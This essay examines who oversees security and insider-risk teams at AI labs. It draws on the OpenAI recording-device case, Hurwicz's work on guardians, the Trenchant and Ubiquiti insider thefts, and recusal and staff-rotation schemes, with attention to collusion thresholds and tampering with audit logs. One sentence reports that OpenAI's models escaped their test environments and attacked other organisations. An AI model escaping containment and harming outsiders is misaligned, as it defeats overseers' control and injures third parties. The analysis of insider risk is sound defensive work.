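# Who watches the watchers at an AI lab: how oversight of security and insider-risk teams can end

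## The question, and who watches whom at an AI lab

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, employ insider-risk teams to monitor employees and contractors for theft, leaks, sabotage or misuse of access. These teams usually work inside or next to a larger security department. Depending on how the lab has set things up, a security engineer may be able to read colleagues' messages, see who has been using an unreleased model and for what, grant or remove access to almost any system, and change the logs that would show all of this.

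A manager usually checks the security engineer, but the manager could be dishonest too, and so could whoever checks the manager. This is the regress of oversight, in which every overseer seems to need another. No company can hire an endless line of overseers, so the practical question is where the line can reasonably stop.

Privileged access means having rights that ordinary staff lack to change systems, permissions or records. An engineer who can add an account to the group allowed to download a model's weights (the numerical values that determine how the model behaves) has privileged access, even if that engineer has never opened a weight file. Break-glass access is emergency access that skips the usual approvals, on the understanding that someone will review it afterwards. For example, if a server fails at three in the morning while the people who approve changes are asleep, the engineer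 on call can use break-glass access to repair it and explain the next day. Every lab probably needs something like this, but a dishonest engineer can abuse it by claiming a plausible emergency if the reviewer is in a hurry.

That reviewer works from an audit log, a record of who did what on a system and when. Most checks on security staff consist mainly of somebody reading such a log, so it matters a great deal who can edit it or switch it off. An administrator who can copy a secret file and then delete the log entry for it needs no accomplice. In that case the collusion threshold, meaning the smallest number of people who must act together to defeat an arrangement undetected, is one.

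Now suppose a different team runs the machine that stores the log, and the administrator cannot touch it. The threshold rises to two, because the administrator needs help from someone on that team. Adding a third person who reads a monthly summary from the logging team leaves the threshold at two, because the first two can send the third a summary that shows nothing wrong. An arrangement with many overseers can therefore still be defeated by a few people working together.

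Whatever the number, something remains that nobody checks. An arrangement's residual trust is the set of people, organisations or machines whose honesty it still relies on after all its checks. (A machine is "honest" here if it does exactly what its makers claim.) In the example with the separate logging team, the lab still trusts that the two teams will not conspire and that whoever wrote the logging software left no secret way in. As far as anyone knows, residual trust never falls to zero, but it can move from one person to several, or from people with a motive to cheat to people without one.

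### Why labs watch their staff at all

On October 13, 2026, the US Justice Department announced a charge against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors allege that he hid an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. He has not been tried and is presumed innocent.

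The details come from the criminal complaint, which ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) both summarise. On September 30 OpenAI staff found the recorder behind a television, plugged into a USB port and wrapped in toilet paper. They concluded that someone had installed it around September 28 and encrypted its contents. The room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere in the offices had filmed Alfozan near the room about half a dozen times that month, although he was not authorised to use it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and on October 5, according to the FBI, it filmed him entering and checking behind the television. The same day he allegedly left a bag unattended in another room, and security staff who opened it found his wallet, identification and a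 second recorder much like the first. The FBI arrested him on October 9.

Prosecutors also rely on what he typed. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*, the complaint describes questions to a workplace productivity tool about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars, and prompts from a chatbot account linked to his wife about building a "continuous audio recorder" and encrypting a memory card. OpenAI said that it had used its own models to understand the device and to identify the employee who planted it. (The company has also used AI to search for leakers.)

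The purpose of the recordings is much less clear. On October 19, Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held in jail as a flight risk, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Prosecutors had pointed to his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. On November 24, Tse released him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Alfozan's lawyer had argued that prosecutors admitted to having no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not finished.

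The next day they asked the court to jail him again. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported that the motion was due for argument on December 3. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports the prosecution's claim that investigators had found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, at least one involving representatives of a foreign government, along with AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content. That would be a lot for a device that sat behind a television for two days, so if the claim holds up, other recording probably went unnoticed.

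Older cases involved company data and no hidden hardware. In *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, the Justice Department accused two Twitter employees of passing non-public information about users, including dissidents, to Saudi officials. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022. In March 2024 the department announced the indictment of a Google engineer named Ding, whom it accused of moving AI trade secrets to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese companies.

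*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, gives a partial picture of how much an ordinary OpenAI employee could reach. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters that it kept most of its code in a single shared repository, so anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's messiness may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now sift through it. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and Slack, a workplace chat service. Staff had raised such worries with top executives and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

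These accounts are anonymous, and OpenAI disputes part of them. It told Reuters that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights. One of the five also said that the company has since restricted access to sensitive work. But the New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) also describes warnings that went nowhere. Two employees emailed executives months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations, and the executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to meet the release date.

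The obvious remedy is tighter control over what employees can access, as researchers urged in DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*. OpenAI seems to be moving that way. According to one of the Reuters sources, executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers in August to improve its security infrastructure. Tighter control is sensible, but it makes the question of who watches the security team much more important, because the team would then have powers that most other employees lack.

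### Juvenal and Glaucon

The best-known form of this question is about nineteen centuries old and comes from the Roman satirist Juvenal, who asked "Sed quis custodiet ipsos custodes?", roughly "But who will guard the guards themselves?" He was writing about marriage, and his point was that it is useless for a husband who distrusts his wife to put her under guard, because the guards are no more trustworthy than she is.

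Some five hundred years earlier, Plato had given the opposite view to Glaucon, a character in the *Republic*. When Socrates argues that the guardians of the ideal city must not get drunk, Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. This is a passing remark about drink and should not be read as a full theory. Plato does not rely on good character alone, either. Later in the same book, Socrates has the guardians tested from childhood and forbids them private property and gold. Still, people continue to hold both views about security teams. Some would choose trustworthy people and let them work. Others think no choice of people is enough, because each new layer of watchers has the same weakness as the last.

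### Hurwicz's way out

The economist Leonid Hurwicz took Juvenal's question as the title of his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He approached it through mechanism design, the part of economics that studies which rules will lead self-interested people to a desired result. In mechanism design, a set of rules consists of the moves open to each player and an outcome function, which determines what happens for every combination of moves.

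Real people can make moves that are not on the list. Hurwicz therefore splits each player's feasible moves, the "true" strategy domain, into legal and illegal strategies. People play the true game, whatever game the rule-maker had in mind. Enforcement succeeds when the outcomes of the true game make illegal strategies less attractive than legal ones. The strong version of this condition requires that, for every player, some legal strategy beats each illegal one. Hurwicz thinks this is too demanding, since a normally law-abiding person may gain nothing from obeying the rules when everyone else is breaking them.

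Hurwicz rejects the claim that Nash equilibria enforce themselves. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing only their own strategy. But the usual argument compares a player's strategy only with other legal ones, and an illegal one may benefit the player more. For example, a lab might write an access policy under which no employee gains by requesting more access than the job requires, but that wouldn't stop an employee from photographing a screen.

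Some invented numbers show how the regress starts. A buyer offers a security administrator $2 million for a file. If discovered, the administrator would keep the payment but lose the equivalent of $5 million in career and liberty. If the chance of discovery is p, the expected value of stealing is 2 − 5p million dollars, compared with zero for staying honest, so theft is profitable only when p is below 0.4. But p depends on a second guardian, who reads the audit log. If that guardian will look away for $500,000, p falls to about zero and the administrator still clears $1.5 million. So the second guardian must also face a risk of discovery, which requires a third guardian, and so on.

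Hurwicz remarks dryly that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". One guardian may watch several others, so fewer are needed, but the capacity for watching can still run out. Enforcement therefore seems impossible at first.

But people do enforce rules all the time, if imperfectly. Hurwicz calls this observation "casual empiricism" and discusses possible reasons for it. Some enforcement needs no human guardian, like the spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit, or the old punishment of leaving a culprit without a boat on an island too far out to swim back from. He ranks these physical devices as perhaps the least important. They may matter more for a computer system, because software can block an action every time. But people still have to install such controls, and can remove them.

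He puts more weight on "intervenors", his term for people who sympathise with the rules, would not break them, and have the power or standing to restrain the guardians below them. He gives certain judges as an example. He thinks such people are rare but do exist, and that one of them at the right level ends the chain. Glaucon in effect assumed that all guardians are like this. A lab would find it hard to recognise such a person in advance, since a patient thief would take care to look like one.

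The remaining solutions work even if everyone is selfish. If corrupt officials answer to elected supervisors, the fear of being voted out gives the supervisors a reason to keep the officials honest. Voters guard the supervisors, who guard the officials, who guard the voters, so the oversight forms a loop. This requires free elections and a public that finds out what is going on. An AI lab has no electorate, and the nearest equivalents are its board, shareholders, customers and the government, most of whom see very little of what a security team does. Some proposals would place outside evaluators inside labs partly for this reason.

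Ambition can also lead officials to expose corruption. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage up in turn. Every level was corrupt, as Juvenal feared. Higher judicial officials, who were not elected, ended the scheme with a sting operation. They didn't need to be unusually virtuous, because the arrests advanced their careers and protected them from blame for the corruption. It was enough that they were outside the bribery and gained more from exposing it than from joining it. A single anecdote shows only that this can happen, and Hurwicz claims no more than that.

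The last idea puts guard 1 in charge of the treasure, has guard 2 check on guard 1 and guard 3 check on guard 2, and gives guard 1 the extra job of watching guard 3. Three guards are enough, and nobody is at the top. This is a small case of mutual monitoring, in which two or more teams check each other instead of relying on a chain of superiors. Hurwicz adds the condition that "watching" must succeed in producing truthful behaviour, and most of the difficulty lies in meeting it.

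Suppose all three guards can reach the treasure. In a straight chain, nobody watches guard 3, who can steal alone, so the collusion threshold is one. If guard 1 watches guard 3, closing the circle, guard 1 will see the theft. Guard 2 should notice if guard 1 keeps quiet, so all three must collude and the threshold is three. But silence is hard to notice, because guard 2 has to know what guard 1 saw to know that guard 1 should have spoken. If guard 2 sees only what guard 1 does, and not what guard 1 fails to do, guards 3 and 1 can steal together and the threshold is two, which is still better than one.

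### Three things to ask of any arrangement

Hurwicz proved that the regress of guardians can sometimes end with a finite number of them, but he did not show which arrangement works in a given place. Finding that out requires studying real arrangements to see what misconduct each one catches, what it misses, and whose honesty it still depends on. Residual trust is the trust an arrangement still places in those people, and the collusion threshold is the number of them who would have to collude for the arrangement to fail.

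OpenAI's handling of the recorder is a first test of these questions. Its staff found the hidden device in a room without a camera, about two days after it was installed, by the company's own estimate. If prosecutors are right about the dozens of files, staff seem to have missed a good deal of earlier recording. As for honesty, the case soon passed to people who don't work for OpenAI: FBI agents, prosecutors, a defence lawyer with every reason to look for flaws in the case, and a judge who found one of the government's theories unproven. But much of their evidence came from the company's own security staff, who found the device, estimated when it was installed, and searched the bag. If the suspect had been one of those staff, he might have known which rooms had no cameras, and OpenAI might have asked him to help find out who did it.

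## The executive who oversaw the inquiry into his own thefts: Trenchant, 2022 to 2026

At Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris, the executive in charge of an inquiry into thefts had committed them himself. Trenchant writes exploits, pieces of code that use a flaw in software to break into phones, browsers and other systems. The most valuable exploits use zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Trenchant sells its tools only to the US government and selected allies. That executive, Peter Williams, had been stealing from the company for two and a half years when he became its general manager in October 2024.

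Much of what follows comes from court filings, which the journalist Kim Zetter pieced together in Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. Williams is an Australian who once worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to the US National Security Agency, on a team that examined security products for classified networks. In 2016 he joined one of the two firms that L3Harris later merged to form Trenchant. To a company following Glaucon's advice to simply hire trustworthy guards, Williams would have looked like a good choice.

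In April 2022 he wrote under a false name to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that buys exploits and resells them to customers including the Russian government. He sold the first tool for about $240,000 in cryptocurrency. He signed a separate contract for each of eight tools, one of them worth $2 million. Together the contracts promised him more than $4 million, of which he received about $1.3 million. Trenchant paid him more than $2.25 million over roughly the same years, so a high salary evidently did not stop him from stealing. His lawyer and family described depression, burnout and money worries, while prosecutors described a growing taste for luxury.

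The charging document, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (2025), divides the thefts into two counts. The first covers seven trade secrets stolen between April 2022 and June 2025, and the second covers an eighth stolen between June and August 6, 2025. The second count is more surprising, because by June 2025 Williams knew the FBI was looking for the thief.

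### The company's review and the FBI's

The FBI told Trenchant in October 2024, the month of Williams's promotion, that some of the company's code had reached a foreign broker. Trenchant confirmed that a seller outside the US was offering a component of one of its products and opened an internal review.

Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) describes what happened next, based on the statement of offence, the account of the facts that the court published with Williams's guilty plea. Williams oversaw "a trusted company investigator", who carried out the inquiry. The investigator found no compromise of the secure network, except that a former employee had "improperly accessed the internet from an air-gapped device". (Air-gapped devices are kept off the internet.) Trenchant gave these findings to the FBI in November 2024.

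The conclusion was narrowly true, since no outsider seems to have broken in. Williams had permission to be on the network, and he copied the code and carried the copy out.

In February 2025 the company called one of its developers to its London office for what he thought was a team-building exercise. There, Williams told him on a video call that the company suspected him of working for another firm and was suspending him. Staff took his devices, and Trenchant later dismissed him. He told the news site TechCrunch that Williams never gave him a reason, and that he learned from colleagues that the company suspected him of stealing exploits for Google's Chrome browser. He denied it, saying that he worked on iPhone exploits and had no access to the Chrome ones. *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025) quotes his description of himself as "a scapegoat".

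Prosecutors said that Williams stood by while the company blamed a subordinate for Williams's own conduct, but the evidence doesn't show that he framed the developer. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* points out that the court documents do not address whether he tried to blame anyone else for the thefts, and that it is unclear whether the tools he sold included Chrome exploits. The former employee in the review's findings may be someone other than the developer, since the developer still worked at Trenchant when the company sent those findings to the FBI.

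Meanwhile the FBI had opened its own investigation in November 2024 and was interviewing staff. In June 2025 Williams sold the eighth tool for $500,000 and delivered the code days before he was due to meet the agents. He met them voluntarily on July 2, and they asked him how someone could have taken the code without setting off internal alarms. Williams suggested that an insider had copied it onto a portable device. He later admitted that he had taken it that way himself.

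The second interview took place at Trenchant's Washington offices on August 6. For about an hour the agents asked what he knew about Operation Zero, and he pretended to know nothing useful. He confessed after they showed him receipts for the cryptocurrency payments, copies of his contracts with the broker, and evidence that he had used anonymous email accounts.

Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets on October 29, 2025. Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced him to 87 months in prison on February 24, 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Prosecutors had asked for nine years. The sentence was at the bottom of the federal guideline range, which CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris exec pleads guilty to selling zero-day exploits to Russian broker* reported from the plea hearing. In May 2026 the court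 ordered him to pay Trenchant and L3Harris $10 million on top of an earlier $1.3 million, according to Zero Day. Prosecutors had wanted $35 million, which matches the estimate Williams gave the FBI of what just two of the tools were worth. Prosecutors have not accused either company of wrongdoing.

### Why the review failed

Williams had "super user" access to the secure network, so he could view all the activity, logs and data on it. He also had authority over the person conducting the review and could suspend the man the company came to suspect. Any one of these powers would be normal for a general manager, but together they let Williams see whatever evidence of his own thefts the network held, hear what the investigator made of it, and act against someone else.

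Nothing in the published record shows that Williams altered a log or told the investigator what to conclude, and he may not have needed to. An honest investigator who reports to the general manager would have to suspect him and then either tell him so or go over his head, and most people would look elsewhere first. The dishonest administrator in the earlier example had to bribe the second guardian, but Williams's second guardian worked for him, so the collusion threshold was one.

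The power to dismiss probably did a different kind of damage. Once a company has removed a suspect, its managers have less reason to keep looking, and the remaining staff have good reason to keep quiet about their doubts. It is a guess that this happened at Trenchant, but the thefts did continue after the dismissal.

Williams told the FBI that his method would not trigger the network's own warnings, so even an independent investigator with the same logs might have found very little. The FBI succeeded by using records of the sale (contracts, payments and email accounts) that were outside the network Williams could watch. Trenchant had also first learned of the leak from the FBI.

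But the FBI was slow. Williams confessed nine months after its investigation began, and in that time he kept running the company and sold another tool. The Justice Department says he kept dealing with the broker even after agents had interviewed him about the thefts. The agents may have had good reasons for leaving him in place while they gathered evidence, but an outside investigation does not by itself stop an ongoing theft.

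### A thief on the repair team

Nickolas Sharp had much less authority than Williams. He was a senior developer at Ubiquiti, which makes wireless networking equipment, and he administered its Amazon cloud accounts. According to the indictment, as summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data*, he used that access in December 2020 to download gigabytes of confidential files and also changed the company's log retention policies, which set how long a system keeps its records.

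Ubiquiti discovered the breach and put Sharp on the team investigating and repairing it. In January 2021, while on that team, he sent the company an anonymous ransom note demanding 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million, for the return of the files and the location of a supposed hidden weakness in Ubiquiti's systems. The company refused, and he published some of the files.

Sharp had disguised his internet address during the theft, but a brief internet outage at his home exposed it. FBI agents searched the house in March 2021. Sharp told them he had not used the service that disguised his address before the company found the breach. When they showed him records that he had bought it in July 2020, about six months before the theft, he replied that someone else must have used his PayPal account.

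A few days later Sharp began talking to journalists as an anonymous whistleblower who had worked on the repairs. He claimed that an unknown hacker had gained full control of Ubiquiti's cloud accounts and that the company was playing this down. Ubiquiti's share price fell by about 20% in two days, cutting its market value by more than $4 billion. Sharp later pleaded guilty to damaging a protected computer, wire fraud and lying to the FBI, as The Record's *Feds get guilty plea in Ubiquiti data extortion case* reported.

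Sharp's advantage came from changing the log settings before anyone knew there was something to investigate. There is no sign that he directed the investigation, and he had no power to dismiss anyone. He probably also learned from being on the team how the company was responding to the ransom note, and his position made his story more believable to the press. As with Williams, some of the strongest evidence was a record he could not edit, proof of an online purchase. The FBI searched Sharp's home about three months after the theft, whereas Williams stole for more than three years. This difference doesn't show that junior thieves are easier to catch, because Sharp revealed his theft by demanding a ransom.

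### What a recusal rule could have caught

Recusal rules keep people out of decisions in which they have a stake. Many rely on people to declare their own conflicts of interest, which would have been useless at Trenchant because Williams would have had to declare that he was the thief. A rule that applied only to suspects would also have failed, because nobody suspected him.

A rule based on access would have worked better. Under such a rule, when something goes missing, the company lists everyone who could have taken it, and nobody on the list may run the inquiry, choose or instruct the investigator, or discipline anyone else on the list. Williams had access to all of Trenchant's products, so he would have been on the list from the day the FBI called. Nobody would have had to accuse him, which matters because few employees would want to suggest that the boss did it.

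If the people on the list are senior, the investigator also has to come from outside their chain of command. Trenchant's parent company, L3Harris, could have sent its own investigator or hired an outside firm. The developer in London would then have put his case to someone other than Williams. He might have said that he had no access to the Chrome exploits, and the investigator could have checked this.

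The same rule would have kept Sharp away from the Ubiquiti investigation, but with a bigger drawback. A cloud administrator is an obvious person to ask when someone has broken into the cloud accounts, and a small company may have only two or three people who know the system well enough to repair it. As a compromise, the company could let those people answer questions and make repairs while somebody else watches, and give the logs to investigators who had no access to the stolen files.

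Any such rule would have missed other conflicts of interest. When Sharp changed the log settings, there was no inquiry to remove him from. A rule based on access would also miss a thief who used a colleague's account, or an investigator who was secretly the thief's friend or was taking the thief's money. Outside bodies have the same problem. The FBI, which caught both men, once employed Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow.

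Uren expects governments to respond to the Trenchant case by encouraging stricter personnel security at private exploit firms, but notes that a defence contractor like L3Harris will already have had fairly strict procedures. More vetting may well help, but Williams had spent years in an intelligence agency, and it is hard to see what another background check in 2022 would have found before he had sold anything.

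### The thieves nobody caught

Williams and Sharp are known because they were caught, after stolen tools turned up with a foreign broker in one case and a ransom note arrived in the other. An employee who copies a file and quietly uses it at a new job, or gives it to a government that keeps it secret, may leave no such signal. Suppose that twenty executives have supervised inquiries into their own thefts, and that the stolen goods surfaced where the FBI could see them in only two of these cases. The public would know of two cases, both solved, and might conclude that outside investigators eventually solve them all.

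When a company's own team catches a thief and the company quietly dismisses them instead of seeking a trial, no court publishes the details, so successes are hidden as well. These two cases therefore can't show how often internal inquiries fail. They also make outside investigators look better than they are, because a federal prosecution almost always involves an agency like the FBI.

One comparison at Trenchant is less open to this objection. The company and the FBI investigated the same leak at the same time. The thief supervised the company's review, which found no network intrusion. The FBI's investigation identified the thief. This is a single case, and the FBI had search warrants and other powers that no company has, but it is better evidence than a count of convictions.

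### An access rule at an AI lab

Suppose an AI lab learns that somebody has copied its newest model's weights, and that 40 people could have done it. If the insider-risk team can read nearly everything, its members are probably among the 40. A rule barring anyone with access from investigating would then take the case away from the lab's specialists when it seems to need them most.

The lab would therefore have to choose a replacement in advance. Its general counsel could sign a contract with an outside forensic firm, which would make its own copy of the logs on the first day. The firm would report to a committee of the board, and nobody on the list of 40 could instruct it, pay it or end its contract. The insider-risk team could still explain how its systems work, but the firm would treat its answers like any other witness's. The FBI should have treated Williams's theory in roughly the same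 way in July 2025, and perhaps it did.

The lab would not want to do this for every alert, because outside firms are expensive and each one learns some of the lab's secrets. If a salesperson emails a customer list to a private account and nobody on the insider-risk team was involved, the team can handle the case. Somebody therefore has to decide which cases are serious enough for an outside firm, and that decision is a weak point. Trenchant could hardly ignore a call from the FBI, but at a lab the first sign of a theft may be an alert on the insider-risk team's own screen, and a dishonest member could mark it as a false alarm before any rule applied. A second person from another department could review closed alerts, but only those still in the system.

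Even with these safeguards, the lab must still trust the general counsel who chose the firm, the board committee that reads its report, and the firm itself, which may hope for more work from the lab. It must also trust that the logs were complete when the firm copied them. If they were, and the alert reached the general counsel, a thief on the insider-risk team would need help from at least one other person, such as the firm's lead investigator, and the collusion threshold would be two. If the thief could delete the entries first, the threshold would still be one. Recusal begins only when somebody reports a problem, and until then the thief keeps the same access.

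## Rotation: compulsory leave in banks and an experiment on bribery

Unlike recusal, rotation takes people away from their work on a fixed date, whether or not anyone suspects anything. The organisation moves people between posts, or sends them on leave while a colleague does their work.

Rotation can expose fraud because the successor opens the same files and answers the same phone calls, and may find something the predecessor was covering up. A short tenure also leaves two people less time to build a corrupt relationship, since each has to learn that the other will return a favour and keep quiet. Rotation is therefore most useful against fraud that needs regular upkeep or an accomplice, and does little to catch or deter a person who steals once, alone.

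### Two weeks away from the desk

Banks rely mainly on the person who takes over the work to uncover wrongdoing. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996), issued after illegal activity had caused large trading losses, recommends that employees in sensitive positions, mainly traders and people who handle wire transfers, spend at least two consecutive weeks a year away from their duties. Most frauds and embezzlements require the wrongdoer's constant presence to adjust records and answer questions before they reach somebody else.

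The absence has to be long enough for pending transactions to clear, and another employee must process the absent person's daily work. The bank must also cut off the absent person's remote access and stop colleagues from carrying out their instructions, since otherwise a trader could keep running the desk while on leave. Managers may grant exceptions but must document them and tell the internal auditors. Small banks may rotate assignments continuously instead. The Federal Reserve revised the guidance in October 2025, but only to remove references to reputational risk.

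The guidance contains no figures on how many frauds compulsory leave has uncovered. The claim that most frauds need constant attendance sounds plausible, but frauds that need no upkeep are harder to discover, so they may be undercounted.

### Jérôme Kerviel's holidays

In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had made unauthorised bets of about €49 billion on stock indices. Closing them left the bank with an overall loss of €4.9 billion. A Paris court convicted him in 2010. Kerviel maintained that his superiors had known what he was doing, but the bank's inspectors concluded that they had not.

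Those inspectors wrote Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008). They found that the manager two levels above Kerviel had formally raised Kerviel's reluctance to take leave in his 2006 and 2007 appraisals, and separately in February and November 2007. The manager accepted Kerviel's explanations, which repeatedly referred to his father's death, and nothing changed. The bank had an interest in presenting Kerviel as a lone deceiver, but this finding embarrasses its own managers, which makes it easier to believe.

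Under the American guidance, the manager would have had to write down the exception and tell the auditors, so at least one person outside the trading desk would have known about it. Refusing a grieving employee is hard for a manager, but easier if the rule applies to everybody.

The inspectors treated the missing leave as one of the lesser warnings. Control staff had queried Kerviel's trades dozens of times, and his managers had also overlooked unusual earnings and cash flows. But Kerviel could answer queries with false explanations, which would have been harder if somebody else had been doing his job. His concealment needed frequent attention, so two weeks away would probably have exposed it, though nobody can test this.

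Kerviel had also worked in the bank's middle office, which monitors traders' risks and checks their transactions, before he became a trader. The bank said that his knowledge of its control procedures had equipped him especially well for unauthorised trading, according to the French finance minister's *Rapport au Premier ministre concernant les enseignements à tirer des événements* (2008). The minister, who finished this preliminary report within days of the bank's announcement, also advised banks to watch for staff who take no leave.

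Moving people between posts can weaken controls if someone goes from checking others to being checked. When Société Générale's inspectors searched for similar frauds among its other traders, the signs they looked for included taking little leave and having come from control work. They examined 315 employees and found nobody using Kerviel's methods. In Institutional Investor's *Recovering from the rogue trader*, Jean-Pierre Mustier, who ran the investment bank, said that middle-office staff could still become traders but that the bank would control them much more carefully. An AI lab has the same problem when an insider-risk analyst who knows what sets off an alert transfers to a research team.

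A change of supervisor helped Kerviel too. His direct manager resigned in January 2007, and the bank left the post empty until April. By the end of March Kerviel had built up a hidden position of €5.5 billion, and that month he signed off the results of his main trading account himself. A new supervisor brings a fresh view but may not understand the work. Kerviel's new manager had no specific knowledge of trading and did not examine the traders' positions in detail.

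Better monitoring of leave was among the bank's first ten corrective measures. PwC (2008), the accounting firm that reviewed the measures for the board, found this one in place by the end of April. It recommended raising the minimum leave in Asia from five consecutive days to ten for high-risk staff, as in the bank's other main locations. Ten working days is two weeks, which is also what American supervisors ask for.

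### Abbink's bribery game

In June 1998 the German government issued a directive on preventing corruption, which called for regular staff rotation in sensitive areas. The economist Klaus Abbink tested whether rotation works, using a laboratory experiment at the University of Bonn. Corruption is hard to measure in a real office, and governments tend to introduce such reforms after a scandal, when officials are already being more careful.

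In the game that Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, describes, one player is a firm and the other a public official, although the instructions never mentioned bribery. The firm may offer the official between one and nine talers, the experiment's currency. Making an offer costs the firm two talers, even if the official rejects it. If the official accepts, the experimenter triples the amount. The official then chooses between an honest decision and a corrupt one, which benefits the firm but takes three talers from each of the 16 other people in the session. For a bribe of six talers, the payoffs are:

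| What happens | Firm | Official | Each of the 16 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bribe, honest decision | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Official accepts the bribe, honest decision | 28 | 54 | 0 |
| Official accepts the bribe, corrupt decision | 48 | 48 | −3 |

If the official returns the favour, the two players gain 24 talers between them and everyone else loses 48. But an official who takes the money and then decides honestly earns 54 instead of 48. If the two will never meet again, the firm should expect this and offer nothing. If they will meet every round, the official gains six talers by cheating the firm but may lose twelve in each later round, once the firm stops paying. (In theory even a fixed pair should stay honest, because nobody has a reason to return a favour in the last round, and the logic then works backwards. Real players often cooperate anyway.)

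Every accepted bribe also carried a 0.3% chance that both players would be thrown out of the game and lose everything they had earned. A pair that exchanged a bribe in all 30 rounds would have faced a total risk of about 9%.

Each session had nine firms and nine officials. In the rotation version, a computer rematched them every round without revealing who their partners were. It drew partners only from hidden groups of three firms and three officials, so a given pair met about ten times without knowing it. Abbink ran three such sessions and compared them with 18 fixed pairs from an earlier experiment he had run with Bernd Irlenbusch and Elke Renner.

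With rotation, the average offer fell 44%, from 2.93 talers to 1.65. The share of rounds with a corrupt decision fell from 43.3% to 14.3%. Average earnings rose from 29.59 talers a round to 32.22 because players did less damage to one another.

Rotation did not make officials noticeably more likely to refuse a bribe, but it did make them more likely to keep the money and decide honestly anyway. Firms with a fixed partner offered 3.43 talers more after a corrupt decision than after an honest one, while firms with changing partners offered 1.20 more. Rotation seems to have worked mainly by making officials and firms less reliable partners in corruption.

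Later experiments support the effect on officials, but the effect on firms is less consistent. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries returned the favour less often when matched with strangers, and German firms offered bribes less often. In *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle* (2020), which studied officials who had committed themselves to returning favours, rotation did not change how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer corrupt decisions.

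Abbink notes that bribery can happen without repeated dealings. People have bribed their way to hosting the Olympic Games, although a city and the committee members who vote on it usually deal with each other only once. Someone who wants a model's weights may also need to buy them only once. The players in his experiment were anonymous, whereas people in an office know one another and can recommend a corrupt colleague. He also left out the costs of rotation, such as training and the loss of familiarity with the work.

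### Company auditors

Company auditing gives a better idea of those drawbacks. Since 2002, American law has required the partner who leads a listed company's audit to step aside after five years, although the same firm can carry on. The European Union went further in 2014 and required listed companies to change audit firms, generally after ten years, though member states may allow longer. A new partner inherits the firm's files and junior staff, whereas a new firm starts with much less knowledge but has less reason to defend its predecessor's mistakes.

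Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang studied the compulsory rotation of audit partners in China. They found that auditors made more corrections to companies' accounts in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The departing partners may have made more corrections because they knew someone else would soon check the accounts, so rotation can help even before it happens.

Changing the whole audit firm looks less promising. Mara Cameran and colleagues examined Italy, which began requiring such changes decades before the rest of the EU, and found that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later. Both studies infer audit quality indirectly rather than by counting frauds, but together they suggest that rotation works better when some of the old knowledge stays.

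### An insider-risk team of eight

Suppose a lab's insider-risk team has eight members who work in four pairs, with one person in each pair handling alerts and the other checking the decisions. Eight people can form 28 different pairs, and a rota can go through all of them in seven weeks. Any two members would then work together about seven weeks a year, instead of all 52 as they would in a fixed pair.

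Suppose that two of the eight are secretly working together. If the lab had drawn fixed pairs by lot, they would have a one in seven chance of being partners, but they would then stay together all year. With the rota they are certain to be partners within seven weeks, for one week at a time. The expected time together is the same. The rota makes it much harder to keep up a fraud that needs constant cover, but it almost guarantees the conspirators an opportunity for a theft that takes one afternoon. This is a serious drawback for a lab that mainly fears the theft of model weights.

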